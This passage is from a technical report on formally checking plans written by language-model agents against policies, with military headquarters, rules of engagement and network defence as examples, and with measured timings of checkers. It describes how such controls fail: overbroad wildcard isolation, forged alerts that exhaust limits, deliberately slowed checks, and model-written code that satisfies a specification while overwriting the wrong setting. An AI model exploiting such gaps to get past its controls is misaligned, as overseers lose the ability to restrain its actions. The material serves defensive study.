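Councilman and colleagues also found this kind of error in real model-written code. The code was meant to set an environment variable, a named setting that programs read, by replacing the line beginning with `key=`. It instead searched for any line beginning with `key`, so it could overwrite a different variable called `keys`. This program would satisfy a specification that required only the right value for `key`.

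Suppose the agent in the headquarters also has a tool `isolate_hosts(pattern)`, and the officer asks it to isolate `ws-14` and `ws-22`. The plan `isolate_hosts("ws-*")` isolates both, along with every other workstation in the building. R1 allows this because it affects no servers. R2, the limit of three isolations, should prevent it, but a checker that counts calls instead of hosts would count only one isolation. The missing rule is that the program may isolate only `ws-14` and `ws-22`.

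That rule concerns what the program does, which is safer than requiring all other hosts to stay connected. Someone might switch off a laptop during the run, which would violate that requirement even though the program didn't disconnect the laptop. A frame condition is also harder to write for a request that names no hosts, such as "deal with the open alerts". The translator can at best limit the plan to hosts that an open alert concerns, and the reader model identifies these only during the run.

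### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a faithful translation. If N is the policy in natural language and P is the formal version, the two must agree on what to authorise in every state the system can reach:

```
for every reachable state s and action a:
    N permits a in s  ↔  P permits a in s
```

The paper calls this mutual entailment. If P permits an action that N forbids, the checker can approve a dangerous plan. For example, CaMeLoT's rule requires only that a plan has requested approval, so it also permits an isolation that a human has refused. If P forbids an action that N permits, the checker raises false alarms. This would happen if P required approval for workstations too. The criterion covers only permissions. A duty such as R3, to close or escalate every ticket, would need a similar comparison of complete runs.

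No software can test mutual entailment directly, because N is ambiguous and any automatic judgement about its meaning is only probable. The paper therefore suggests weakening the criterion in three ways, each of which is still an open research problem:

- **Grounding:** The authors of a policy first define the terms it uses. For R1, they would have to decide whether a laptop that runs a shared database is a workstation.
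- **Checkability:** They restrict the wording of N or the form of P until an automatic comparison becomes reliable enough to be useful.
- **Synthesis:** The translation method comes with a limit on how far P can differ from N, and it can update P as the task develops.

### From a request to formulas

Nikolaou and colleagues restrict the form of P in CaMeLoT's third experiment. A language model reads the user's request but never writes a formula. It fills in one of ten standard forms, called typed obligations, and trusted software rejects any form that names an unknown tool and translates the rest into temporal logic. Four of the forms are:

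| Obligation | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All-path existence | Every run calls a | `AF(call_a)` |
| Precedence | b may run only after a | `AG(call_b → a_called)` |
| Enabled reachability | After a, it is still possible to call b | `AG(call_a → EF(call_b))` |
| Side-effect allowlist | Only tools in the set A may change anything | `AG(no call to a state-changing tool outside A)` |

Nikolaou and colleagues first tested whether the model could identify the actions needed for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In 85 tasks (87.6%), the state-changing tools it identified exactly matched those in the known solution. In three more, it correctly made an action depend on a condition in the request. The exact-match rate was lowest for the banking tasks, at 75.0%.

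This test compared only the names of tools, not their arguments, so it would treat "delete these two files" and "delete every text file" as the same requirement. The allowlist has a similar weakness because it is a frame condition for tools but not for the objects they act on. It would stop a plan that deletes files when the user only asked for a summary, but not one that deletes the wrong files.

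In the second test, four models wrote formulas directly. A task counted as clean if every formula had valid syntax and used only known names. GPT-4.1 nano's formulas were clean in 12 of the 97 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 94 and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 96. With the typed obligations, Haiku's were clean in all 97. These obligations thus matter most with weak models. Clean formulas can still have the wrong meaning. Haiku's were clean even in the nine tasks where it failed to identify the right actions.

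The third test used 20 requirements, each with one correct and one faulty plan written by hand. The extracted formulas accepted all the correct plans and rejected all the faulty ones, and they matched formulas written by the researchers. But a matching formula can still leave out part of the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The extracted rule requires only that changing the password remains possible after the check, so it rejects a plan with no step for changing the password but would accept one that always changes it.

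The user can help find such gaps. Councilman and colleagues translate a request into a formal language that resembles ordinary English, so the user can confirm the translation. This check won't settle details that neither the request nor the translation mentions. For instance, a request to create a file at a certain path leaves open what the file contains and who owns it.

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a system for farm robots in which one language model writes the mission plan and another independently writes a temporal formula. The two models initially compare only the number of tasks, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that sharing more information biased them. Software then generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and a human or a model from a different company decides whether the runs match the request. A model checker compares the plan with the formula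 only after this review.

An officer could judge sample runs without knowing any logic. If the request for `ws-14` and `ws-22` had no frame condition, one sample might show the agent isolating a third workstation, and the officer would notice. But with only a few samples, that run might not appear.

### From a policy document to formulas

People have more time to work on standing policies, which they can reuse for many requests. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a language model draft the contracts and policies from existing documents. They then checked each document clause by clause to make sure there was a formula for every rule about changing data that could be enforced from the sequence of tool calls alone. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

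While auditing the experiments' results, He and colleagues found errors that the review had missed. They corrected rules they had formalised incorrectly and added others that were missing. These changes improved the final rules, but they also make Soteria's perfect compliance score weaker evidence of how the first version would have performed in service. In a headquarters, an audit might reveal a missing rule only after the damage was done.

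Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the policy document into formulas for an SMT solver, and experts can correct the formulas. Later, three models separately translate each answer. The service approves the answer only if the solver finds that the translations agree and that the answer follows from the policy.

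An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%, but they define soundness unusually, as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. Of the 1,689 decisions, ten (0.6%) were wrong approvals. The service approved 179 answers, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. It approved only 14.9% of the valid answers. With one translation instead of three, it approved 28.0% of the valid answers but made 27 wrong approvals.

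This test used the policies as the language model wrote them, without human correction. In a smaller test with an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction eliminated the two wrong approvals and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5%. The test had only 62 cases, and the reviewers had used some of them during the correction.

Many of the problems were in the policy itself. The airline offered refunds for departures at least five hours late, but it was unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim one. Another passage denied refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, while a later section listed exceptions. The language model had turned the passage denying refunds into a rule without exceptions, so the formulas contradicted each other when the airline had refused to let a passenger board. A person has to decide what such passages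 mean, preferably before an agent relies on them.

Translating a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again can reveal some translation errors without a human. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, does this with legal rules and uses a solver to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method tries to find and repair the faulty step. Agreement is evidence of a faithful translation, but both versions can contain the same misreading. For example, if a rule requires approval but the first formula requires only a request for approval, the English version will probably mention only a request, and the second formula will match the first.

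### How many requirements software can enforce

Many requirements are too vague to translate at all. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no rules, and another 19 gave only goals such as refusing "anything unsafe". Hong and colleagues then examined 126 more precise requirements for three agents and judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 of them, or 74%:

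| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by software |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. The rest needed simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Hong and colleagues designed these checks to run during the task. A checker that examines the plan beforehand would have to either prove that the ticket's owner will match the customer or leave the comparison to the interpreter.

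The overall figure is at best a rough guide for a headquarters. Language models wrote the medical requirements because the original benchmark had none. Hong and colleagues also gave every requirement equal weight, although the 33 that software could not enforce may include the most important ones.

Those 33 concern the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. Order is less of a problem for control programs, because the checker can see the sequence of tool calls, but common sense is harder. For example, one rule forbids the customer-service agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that software can enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want you to pay for my hotel" has asked explicitly but would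 get nothing. The new rule is precise because it replaces judgement with a proxy, a measurable sign that usually but not always matches what the rule is meant to detect.

Hong and colleagues also prefer standing rules to rules for individual tasks, which someone has to write for each request. They think users are unlikely to write these rules in formal notation and language models are too unreliable to do it. This is a good reason not to rely on extracted rules for protection against serious harm. But standing rules cannot express that this officer wanted only `ws-14` and `ws-22` isolated, so a headquarters needs both kinds of rule.

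### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are directives on when and how armed forces may use force. They translate complex laws and policies into simpler instructions, according to the Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024), which announces a workshop on drafting such rules for AI. Rules of engagement are therefore a natural starting point for a formal policy. *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, a post from the Stanford research centre CISAC, argues that they suit AI because they are specific and concrete but also flexible.

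Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go further by proposing to run such rules as software. Their architecture registers each AI agent to a legally responsible person and attaches machine-readable legal documents to the agent. When the agent acts, software evaluates these documents using the law in force at that time. For military use, the documents would include rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A legal officer would review the clauses, and some clauses would need approval from several officers. The architecture checks actions at run time, but a checker could also use the deterministic clauses before execution. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical tests as open tasks.

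Civil aviation provides a more developed example. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues translated some of the Rules of the Air, which govern pilots' behaviour, into temporal logic. They used a model checker to test a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system against the translated rules. Some passages of the Rules were ambiguous, and formalising all of the Rules would have been impractical.

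Military rules differ widely in how much a formal version leaves out, as these hypothetical examples show:

| Rule | Possible formal version | What the formal version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of an area | No part of the planned route crosses a given polygon | Little, if the map is right and the drone keeps to its route |
| Act only at certain times | The strike call runs between 06:00 and 18:00 | Little, if the interpreter tests the clock just before the call |
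| Get approval | An authorised officer has approved this action against this target | Whether the officer considered the case properly |
| Spare protected objects | The target is not on the no-strike list | Protected objects that nobody has listed |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm | Expected civilian deaths are below a fixed number | The military advantage of the attack |
| Respond only to hostile intent | An aircraft has come within 5 km and ignored two radio calls | Why it did so |

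The first four are mostly comparisons with coordinates, times and lists, which a checker can handle well. But a list captures only part of the law, because the law of armed conflict protects civilian objects whether or not anyone has listed them. A hospital can also lose its protection if a force uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, though normally only after the force ignores a warning. A translator that misses this exception makes the same mistake as the one that misread the airline's refund policy.

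The last two rules depend on judgement. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A programmer could write this as an inequality:

```
expected_harm(attack) ≤ k × expected_advantage(attack)
```

A solver could easily check the inequality, but the law gives no value for k and no common unit for civilian lives and military advantage. A fixed limit on deaths avoids this problem by leaving out military advantage. It would permit an attack that stays below the limit but achieves almost nothing, which could be unlawful. It might also forbid a lawful attack that would save many lives.

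Hostile intent usually means the threat of an imminent use of force. Commanders infer it from behaviour, which can have more than one explanation. An airliner with a broken radio would meet the formal condition in the table, and an attacker who answers the radio would not. An enemy who learns the condition can also avoid meeting it.

The case for formal rules is still strong. Writing them forces lawyers and commanders to settle ambiguities in advance, when there is time for discussion, instead of leaving them to a tired officer or a language model. Everyone can then examine the rules and test them on past cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people can tighten an explicit policy without accidentally permitting something it used to forbid, as long as its terms keep the same meaning.

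One objection to precise rules is that they can displace the judgement they were meant to support. Once the software accepts a strike because expected deaths are below the limit, an officer may stop asking whether the strike is worth any deaths. This is a serious objection to treating a proxy such as expected deaths as permission to strike. It is weaker when the proxy is only an additional limit, so that a strike above the limit is forbidden and a strike below it still needs a human assessment. But additional limits can also do harm. If the rule for hostile intent is too strict, soldiers may be unable to defend themselves in time.

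For proportionality, the formal rule could require a human assessment. R1 already has this form. The checker can prove that no path isolates a server without approval, but it doesn't determine whether the server should be isolated. Similarly, it could prove that every path to a strike includes a proportionality assessment of the same target by an authorised officer. The officer would still have to weigh the harm against the advantage. An officer who receives dozens of these requests an hour may start approving them without much thought, and the checker would still accept the plans.

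## Which checks fit into tactical time limits

A checker that enforces these rules also has to finish in time. If an intruder is spreading through a headquarters' network, a proof completed after the intruder reaches the command server is useless. The time available varies enormously between military tasks, and so does the time different checks take.

### How long a headquarters can wait

Close-in missile defence leaves the least time. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes just over two. A language model can need that long just to write a plan. Ships' close-in guns instead run fixed software that assessors can certify in advance, so there is no new program to check.

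Mission planning is at the other extreme. An air headquarters traditionally plans a day's sorties in a cycle of about 72 hours, which is long enough for even slow checks.

How long defenders have to respond to a network intrusion depends on how soon the intruder can reach the next machine. That may take hours for a cautious human or seconds for an automated attack. Defenders usually don't know which they face when the first alert arrives, so they have to set a time limit in advance.

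The US Air Force has timed parts of air battle management, the direction of aircraft and weapons during an operation, in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, battle managers, software companies and Air Force developers worked on choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of humans alone.

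Two companies delivered over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of the humans, according to BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy*. To keep pace, a checker that examined them one at a time would have to spend under 0.6 seconds on each, so a headquarters would probably check only the option an officer selects.

DASH 3, in September 2025, used a coalition-led simulated combat scenario. This time the software had to produce whole courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, force mix and routes. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, the AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the best systems' options were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

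The comparison probably favors the machines, since it sets the best systems against typical human performance. The Air Force calls the machines "up to 90% faster", which doesn't quite match the drop from 19 minutes to less than one, a reduction of about 95%, so the two figures may come from different comparisons. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Edwards (2026) covers a later round of the series in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

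The DASH figures suggest two time limits for a control program. If the agent takes over work from a human team, it can spend several minutes on checking and still be much faster than the team. But if the enemy uses similar software, the headquarters may have to react as fast as the machines do, in ten seconds to a minute. The DASH times cover generating the options, so any formal check would add to them.

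### The budget for one request

Suppose the plan must take effect within T seconds of the request. The planner model writes a first plan, the checker rejects it, and the model repairs it r times before a plan passes. The plan then needs e seconds to run, including any wait for approval. The whole process is fast enough if

```
(w₀ + c₀) + (w₁ + c₁) + … + (wᵣ + cᵣ) + e  ≤  T
```

where wᵢ is the time to write attempt i and cᵢ is the time to check it. If every attempt takes equally long, this becomes (r + 1)(w + c) + e ≤ T.

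Suppose the time limit is 60 seconds, a plan takes ten seconds to run, and the model writes each attempt in three seconds. A one-second check leaves time for the first plan and 11 repairs, while a 15-second check leaves time for the first plan and only one repair. A slow check also delays plans that need no repair.

The number of repairs depends heavily on how much the policy requires. In TACIT, whose type checker mainly controls which data and resources a program may use, Odersky and colleagues found that only 0.32% to 7.93% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the tasks. Those programs needed an average of 1.06 to 1.39 consecutive retries. Even the highest figures combined would mean only about 11 extra attempts per 100 programs. Soteria's policies require more, and over half of its plans failed the first check even with the library of procedures.

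Repeated failure is also a sign that further retries may fail. In Soteria, 48.5% of plans passed on the first attempt. If every retry had the same independent chance of passing, only about 0.25% of plans would still fail after eight retries, but 4.4% did. Evidently, some requests are much harder than others, or the model keeps making the same mistake. A headquarters with little time should therefore stop after a few failed repairs and use the remaining seconds for something else.

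### Checks that take a second or less

TACIT's compiler checks a typical program in under a second once it has warmed up. It is slower at first because it runs on the Java virtual machine, which has to load and optimise the compiler's code. A headquarters would need to keep the compiler running to avoid this delay on the first request of an attack. Odersky and colleagues found that when a program failed the check, most of the delay came from the language model writing a new one.

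Checks on a workflow's graph are faster still. Xavier and colleagues timed Agentproof's structural checks, such as the search for dead ends, on artificial graphs. The median time was 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds for 1,000 and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000. Among the larger graphs, the time grows faster than the number of nodes, but the network-defence program has only about ten steps.

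Xavier and colleagues give no separate time for Agentproof's check of every path against rules about the order of calls. That check should also be fast on a small program, because there are few combinations to search. Applying compiled rules to a log of 1,000 events took four milliseconds, but that is monitoring, which covers only the path a run took.

Certificates take the least time to check. Cai and colleagues measured Keel inside the Linux kernel, where 98.6% of certificates took about 12 to 13 microseconds. The other 1.4%, which were larger, took a median of 55 microseconds, half as long as with the older, unverified checker. Keel also has a proven limit on its running time, which is especially useful when there is a deadline. The limit is given in elementary steps rather than seconds, but engineers could time a step on their own machine and use the certificate's size to calculate the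 longest a check could take.

However, Keel's times do not include the search for the proof, which the officer also has to wait for. Keel's speed matters more when a small onboard computer receives plans with finished proofs from a larger machine.

Nikolaou and colleagues give no verification times for CaMeLoT. Its state machines for short plans are small, so the model checker is probably quick, but a headquarters would have to time it before relying on it.

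Run-time monitoring can even save time. In one of Soteria's tests, He and colleagues found that a median step took about one second with the monitor and about 2.5 seconds without it. The monitor only compares a call with the log, which takes almost no time, and blocking a bad call early keeps the agent from taking a long detour.

### Eight states at ten seconds each

Solvers are much harder to fit into a budget. Soteria gives its verifier up to ten seconds for each state of a plan, and the median plan has eight states when the library of procedures is available. One attempt can therefore take

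```
8 states × 10 seconds = 80 seconds
```

before any repair. That is already longer than the AI systems in DASH 3 needed to produce a course of action. If the first plan and all eight retries took this long, checking alone would last 720 seconds, or 12 minutes. Without the library, the median plan has 11 states, and the same calculation gives 16.5 minutes. Half of all plans are at least as large as the median, so some could take even longer.

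This is a worst case, and typical times are probably much shorter. He and colleagues report how long Soteria's planner took per turn of a conversation with an airline customer:

| Model | Median | 75th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 s | 0.88 s | 4.67 s |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 s | 1.44 s | 7.95 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 s | 3.03 s | 7.02 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 s | 5.04 s | 7.84 s |

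It is unclear whether these times include verification. He and colleagues describe them as the latency of the planner's API, the interface to the language model, which suggests the times cover only the model's replies. But they also say the times reflect the delay a user experiences, which would include the verifier. If the times include verification, the solver almost never reached its limit, because reaching it on a single state would take ten seconds and at least 99% of turns took less than eight. If they don't, the paper contains no measurement of how long the checks took.

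Lowering the limit to one second per state would reduce the worst case for an eight-state plan to eight seconds. This would cause more false alarms, because the checker would have to reject any plan with a state that takes the solver two seconds to prove. Checking the states in parallel might avoid this. If the formulas for the eight states can run on eight processors, one attempt would take about ten seconds at most with the original limit.

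### Why the slowest cases matter more than the median

The right figure for choosing a checker or a planner model is the share of cases that exceed the time limit, not the median time. Half of all cases take longer than the median, and a plan that finishes early does not make up for one that misses its deadline.

In Soteria's figures, the median time for Claude Opus 4.6 is five times that for GPT-5.4-mini, but their 99th percentiles are almost the same. With an eight-second limit, both would miss at most 1% of deadlines, so the headquarters could choose the model that writes better plans. With a two-second limit, Claude Opus 4.6 would miss more than half and GPT-5.4-mini at most a quarter.

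A delay that affects 1% of requests is likely to occur at least once during a long attack. If an agent handles 100 requests and each independently has a 1% chance of missing the deadline, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

In practice, the delays would probably be correlated. A large attack produces more alerts and more complicated requests while also putting more load on the computers, so slow cases would tend to occur together, when delays do the most harm. He and colleagues ran their language models through cloud services. A headquarters that disconnects from outside networks during an intrusion would need a model on its own machines, which might be slower.

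Solver instability also makes slow cases hard to predict, so testing the checker on last month's plans is a poor guide to how long next month's slowest check will take. Type checks and searches through small graphs are easier to plan for because their running time depends mainly on the size of the program. An intruder could also exploit an unpredictable checker by causing requests that lead to slow checks. If headquarters rejects every plan that times out, the intruder could disable the agent without getting any forbidden call approved.

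### Simulation

Simulation tests what a plan does in a model of the world, and it takes much longer. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes a system that checks drone programs written by a language model. Software and the language model first check the program's text for syntax errors, misuse of the drone's functions and misunderstandings of the mission. A simulator then flies the mission, and the language model compares the flight with what the user asked for. If a check fails, the planner receives the reason and tries again.

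Across five types of mission, the median time per attempt ranged from 49 to 585 seconds, excluding simulation. Including simulation and all repairs, a successful run took from about two minutes for a search-and-track mission to 2.4 hours for a radio tower inspection. The tower inspections needed 12.8 attempts on average. Most of the time went into writing the programs and simulating the flights. The text check took at most 30% of the total time and the flight check at most 25%. These experiments mainly used o3-mini, an old model by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one would probably need fewer attempts.

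Simulation was worth running when there was time for it. Of 151 programs that passed the text checks, 103 later failed. Without simulation, delivery programs flew straight into a building in eight of ten runs. The text checks were not formal proofs, so a solver with a map might have found some of these errors without a simulator. The model that judged the flights was also unreliable, accepting three of 12 flights that experts had rejected.

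A headquarters could use this method the day before a mission, but not while an aircraft is waiting for a new route. In that case, it could at most rely on standard procedures it had simulated in advance.

### What to do when time runs out

The simplest response to a timeout is to refuse the plan. This keeps the checker sound, and it is the right choice if a delay does little harm. For example, an agent that fails to update an inventory in time can try again a minute later.

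But refusing to run a plan can be dangerous. In the network-defence example, a plan that never starts obeys R1, R2 and R3 while the intruder moves on to the next machine. Similarly, if the checker rejects a drone's new route, the drone may continue on the old one, towards the danger that the new route was meant to avoid.

One could argue that an unproved plan is better than none in such cases. Let p be the probability that the plan does serious harm, L the loss if it does, and D the loss from doing nothing. If the plan would otherwise prevent D entirely, running it is worthwhile only if

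```
p × L  <  D
```

When an error would be irreversible, such as a strike on the wrong target, L can be so large that even a small p rules out the action. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows p. Plans that time out are probably more complicated than average, so the error rate of ordinary plans likely underestimates p. An officer with seconds to decide can't do much better than guess it.

A fallback plan verified beforehand is usually a better answer. If an alert concerns a server and the new plan is not ready, the fallback might limit that server's connections to a short list and call an officer. It needs no new proof, only a quick test that its preconditions currently hold. However, it must start early enough to finish within the time limit. If the limit is 60 seconds and the fallback takes ten seconds to run, the checker must stop after 50 seconds.

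The fallback should be simple because it has to be safe in every situation where time can run out. It must also be safe if the enemy triggers it on purpose. If every timeout made the headquarters cut itself off from the outside, an intruder could isolate it by slowing down the checker. The intruder would gain much less if the fallback only limited a few connections for ten minutes.

AeroEval refers the problem to a person when its attempts run out, which happened in six of the 50 runs with o3-mini. This is sensible if the person has time to understand the problem, but people are slow compared with these limits. They took 19 minutes in DASH 3, although judging a finished plan should take less time than devising one. A person who first hears about the problem 50 seconds into a 60-second limit can only approve or reject the plan on instinct.

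The headquarters could instead alert the officer as soon as the request arrives and let the check run at the same time. The officer then has the full 60 seconds to study the situation, and the checker can show which rules it has already proved. If no answer comes before the deadline, the fallback runs, including when the officer never responds to `request_approval`.

Fast checks should come first, because a plan that fails them can go back for repair while there is still time. Suppose one plan language supported type checks, graph checks and a solver, and the limit was 60 seconds, with ten reserved for the fallback. Writing a plan at Claude Opus 4.6's median speed and checking its types would take under four seconds, and the graph check would add almost nothing. If the first plan passed both checks, the solver would have about 46 seconds, or just under six for each of eight states.

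Reusing plans would save even more time. He et al. suggest storing plans for tasks of the same type. Once the checker has proved that a plan is safe for every host, a request for another host needs no new proof unless the policy or the tool contracts have changed.

### The methods compared

The times in this table come from different machines, programs and policies, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

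| Method | What it can establish | Main assumptions | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and capability checks (TACIT) | Which tools and data a program can use; R1 if the tools have suitable types | The compiler and the trusted library are correct | Under 1 s per program once warm |
| Data-flow analysis | Limits on values and counts, such as R2; no forbidden flow of data | Source labels and declared tool behaviour are right | No comparable measurement |
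| Graph checks (Agentproof) | No dead ends; required human steps; some rules about order | The graph contains every step and path | About 105 ms for structural checks on 5,000 nodes; order rules not timed separately |
| Model checking (CaMeLoT) | Order of calls; required steps; trust level of arguments | The state machine includes every real path | Missing |
| Bounded model checking | Rules that depend on branch conditions, up to a set number of loop rounds | The bound covers every run; tool models are right | No comparable measurement |
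| Contracts and a solver (Soteria) | Tool preconditions; progress; rules that relate several calls | Contracts, translation and solver are correct | Limit of 10 s per state; actual checking time unclear |
| Proof-carrying code (Keel) | Any condition for which somebody supplies a proof | The checker asks for the right condition | 12–13 µs for 98.6% of certificates; finding the proof not included |
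| Simulation (AeroEval) | Behaviour in the simulated runs only | The simulator is realistic and the judgement of the flight is right | About 2 minutes to 2.4 hours per successful run, including writing and repairs |

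## What cannot be verified from the program

A faster checker would not change what its verdict means. Suppose a version of the network-defence program isolates workstations directly, asks for approval for every other host, and stops isolating after three. The checker accepts it, the word "verified" appears on the officer's screen, and the officer concludes that the plan is safe to run. That conclusion needs six assumptions:

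1. The checker is correct.
2. The rules capture everything that matters.
3. The tools behave as their contracts say.
4. The information that the plan reads is true.
5. Nothing relevant changes between the check and the action.
6. Plans that are harmless one at a time are also harmless together.

The first two have failed in practice. BCF's proof checker had 13 bugs, and Soteria's policies had gaps that its designers noticed only when they audited their results. The other four can fail even if the checker is perfect and the officers have thought of every rule.

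### Forged alerts, old inventories and slow firewalls

An intruder who controls one computer could use it to send three forged alerts about healthy workstations. The plan isolates all three and reaches R2's limit. When a genuine fourth alert arrives about the computer the intruder controls, the plan skips the isolation and closes the ticket. R1, R2 and R3 all hold, but the intruder stays connected because of a limit meant to contain a faulty plan.

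The headquarters could add the rule "isolate only compromised hosts". A sound checker would then reject the plan, because nothing in the plan's text implies that a host named in an alert is compromised. The proof would succeed if the contract of `get_open_alerts` specified that every alert is true, but then whether the plan obeys the rule would depend on whether the alerts are in fact true.

The plan can act on a wrong inventory entry even without an attacker. Suppose the inventory lists `ws-14` as a workstation, but last week a technician moved the headquarters' message service onto that machine. The solver proved R1 by assuming the contract of `look_up_role`, under which a host with the role "workstation" really is one. The proof is still valid, but the contract is false, so the plan disconnects the message service without asking anyone.

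`isolate_host` could also return as soon as it has sent its command to the firewall, even if the firewall needs another minute to apply it. According to the contract, the host has no connections once the call returns. The plan would therefore close the ticket while the intruder is still active. Engineers could verify the tool's code, but that proof would need an assumption about the firewall.

People who act on several reports have the same problem. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former platoon leader of US Army Rangers describes a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were among the wounded. A rule requiring two confirmations before opening fire would have permitted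 the order.

### Changes after the check

A time-of-check to time-of-use error occurs when a condition changes after software checks it but before the software acts on it. In the headquarters, the plan might require an officer's approval to isolate a backup server. While the officer considers the request, the main server fails and the backup takes over. The officer approves what still looks like a minor step, and the plan cuts off the only working server.

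The plan could look up the server's role again after the approval, which would shorten the time between the lookup and the isolation from minutes to milliseconds. A tool that locks the inventory record, reads it and isolates the host in a single operation would prevent the record from changing in between, but the main server could still fail at that moment.

### Ten requests with three isolations each

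R2 limits each request to three isolations. Ten requests can therefore disconnect 30 workstations, and each of the ten plans can have a valid proof. In an office with 40 workstations, three quarters of the staff would be offline. An intruder who can forge alerts could cause this deliberately.

The obvious remedy is a limit for the whole headquarters, such as five isolated hosts at any time. A single plan's text does not contain the current total, so the interpreter has to keep track of it. The interpreter must also check and raise the total in one step. Otherwise, two plans running at once could both read a total of four and each isolate one more host, bringing the total to six.

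Choosing the number is harder. A real infection of 30 workstations requires 30 isolations, and a limit of five would help the attacker. A limit on one tool also misses combinations of different tools. One agent might isolate a workstation that a second agent needs to send orders to a drone. If neither agent's policy covers the other's work, both plans pass. To prevent this, the headquarters as a whole would need a rule, such as a list of functions that must stay available, and somebody would have to keep that list complete.

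### Unknown before the run, or beyond any check

Some of these gaps close once the program is running, so Nikolaou and colleagues left part of CaMeL's policy to run-time checks. For example, a calendar entry's description may be trustworthy only if the user wrote it. The planner model has no information about the author when it writes the plan, so CaMeLoT marks the description as tainted. CaMeL can look up the author during the run.

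A run-time check compares values that software can read. How much it settles depends on how those values relate to the fact in question:

| Question | What the program's text can settle | What a run-time check can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does every path to a server's isolation include an approval? | The whole question | Only the path that the run takes |
| Who can read this file now? | Nothing | The whole question, because the access list determines who can read it |
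| Is the drone inside the permitted area? | Only whether the planned route is | The question, within the error of the position signal |
| Is the vehicle in the picture a missile launcher? | Nothing | Whether the available sensors agree that it is |
| Is the attack proportionate? | Only whether the plan requires an assessment | Only whether someone has recorded an assessment |

The file and the drone's position are unknown in advance, but the system can obtain them when it needs them. A later check can therefore take over from the static checker, but it must run just before the call so that its information is current and it can still prevent the action.

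The vehicle is different because a second sensor may reveal that the first was wrong, so more checks can make an error less likely. But each check compares one sensor report with another, so a decoy that fools both sensors passes. Even with perfect sensors, an officer would still have to judge proportionality by weighing the harm against the advantage.

Sensors also limit what a formally verified safety function for a robot can guarantee. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes an inspection robot for nuclear sites whose ordinary navigation software may make unsafe movements. A small separate program monitors the robot and stops it. The robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres, so the requirement doesn't cover obstacles that its sensors miss. Benjumea and colleagues model-checked the stopping program and used Dafny to verify its connection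 to the rest of the software.

The proof covers only obstacles that the robot detects. The program receives distances from a laser scanner and reacts if the smallest one is below the threshold. If the scanner misses a pane of glass, the robot can hit it even though the program meets its requirement. Benjumea and colleagues therefore exclude sensor data processing and overall system safety from the method's scope.

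### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes some of its rules during the run. The designer supplies general rules in English, such as not to harm anyone, and the robot maintains a map of regions and objects. A language model turns the rules and the map into temporal-logic formulas without ever seeing the user's request. One formula might forbid the robot from entering a region where a person is standing.

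Software then converts the formulas into an automaton and steps the robot's proposed plan through it. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formulas. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever plan the robot's own language model proposes.

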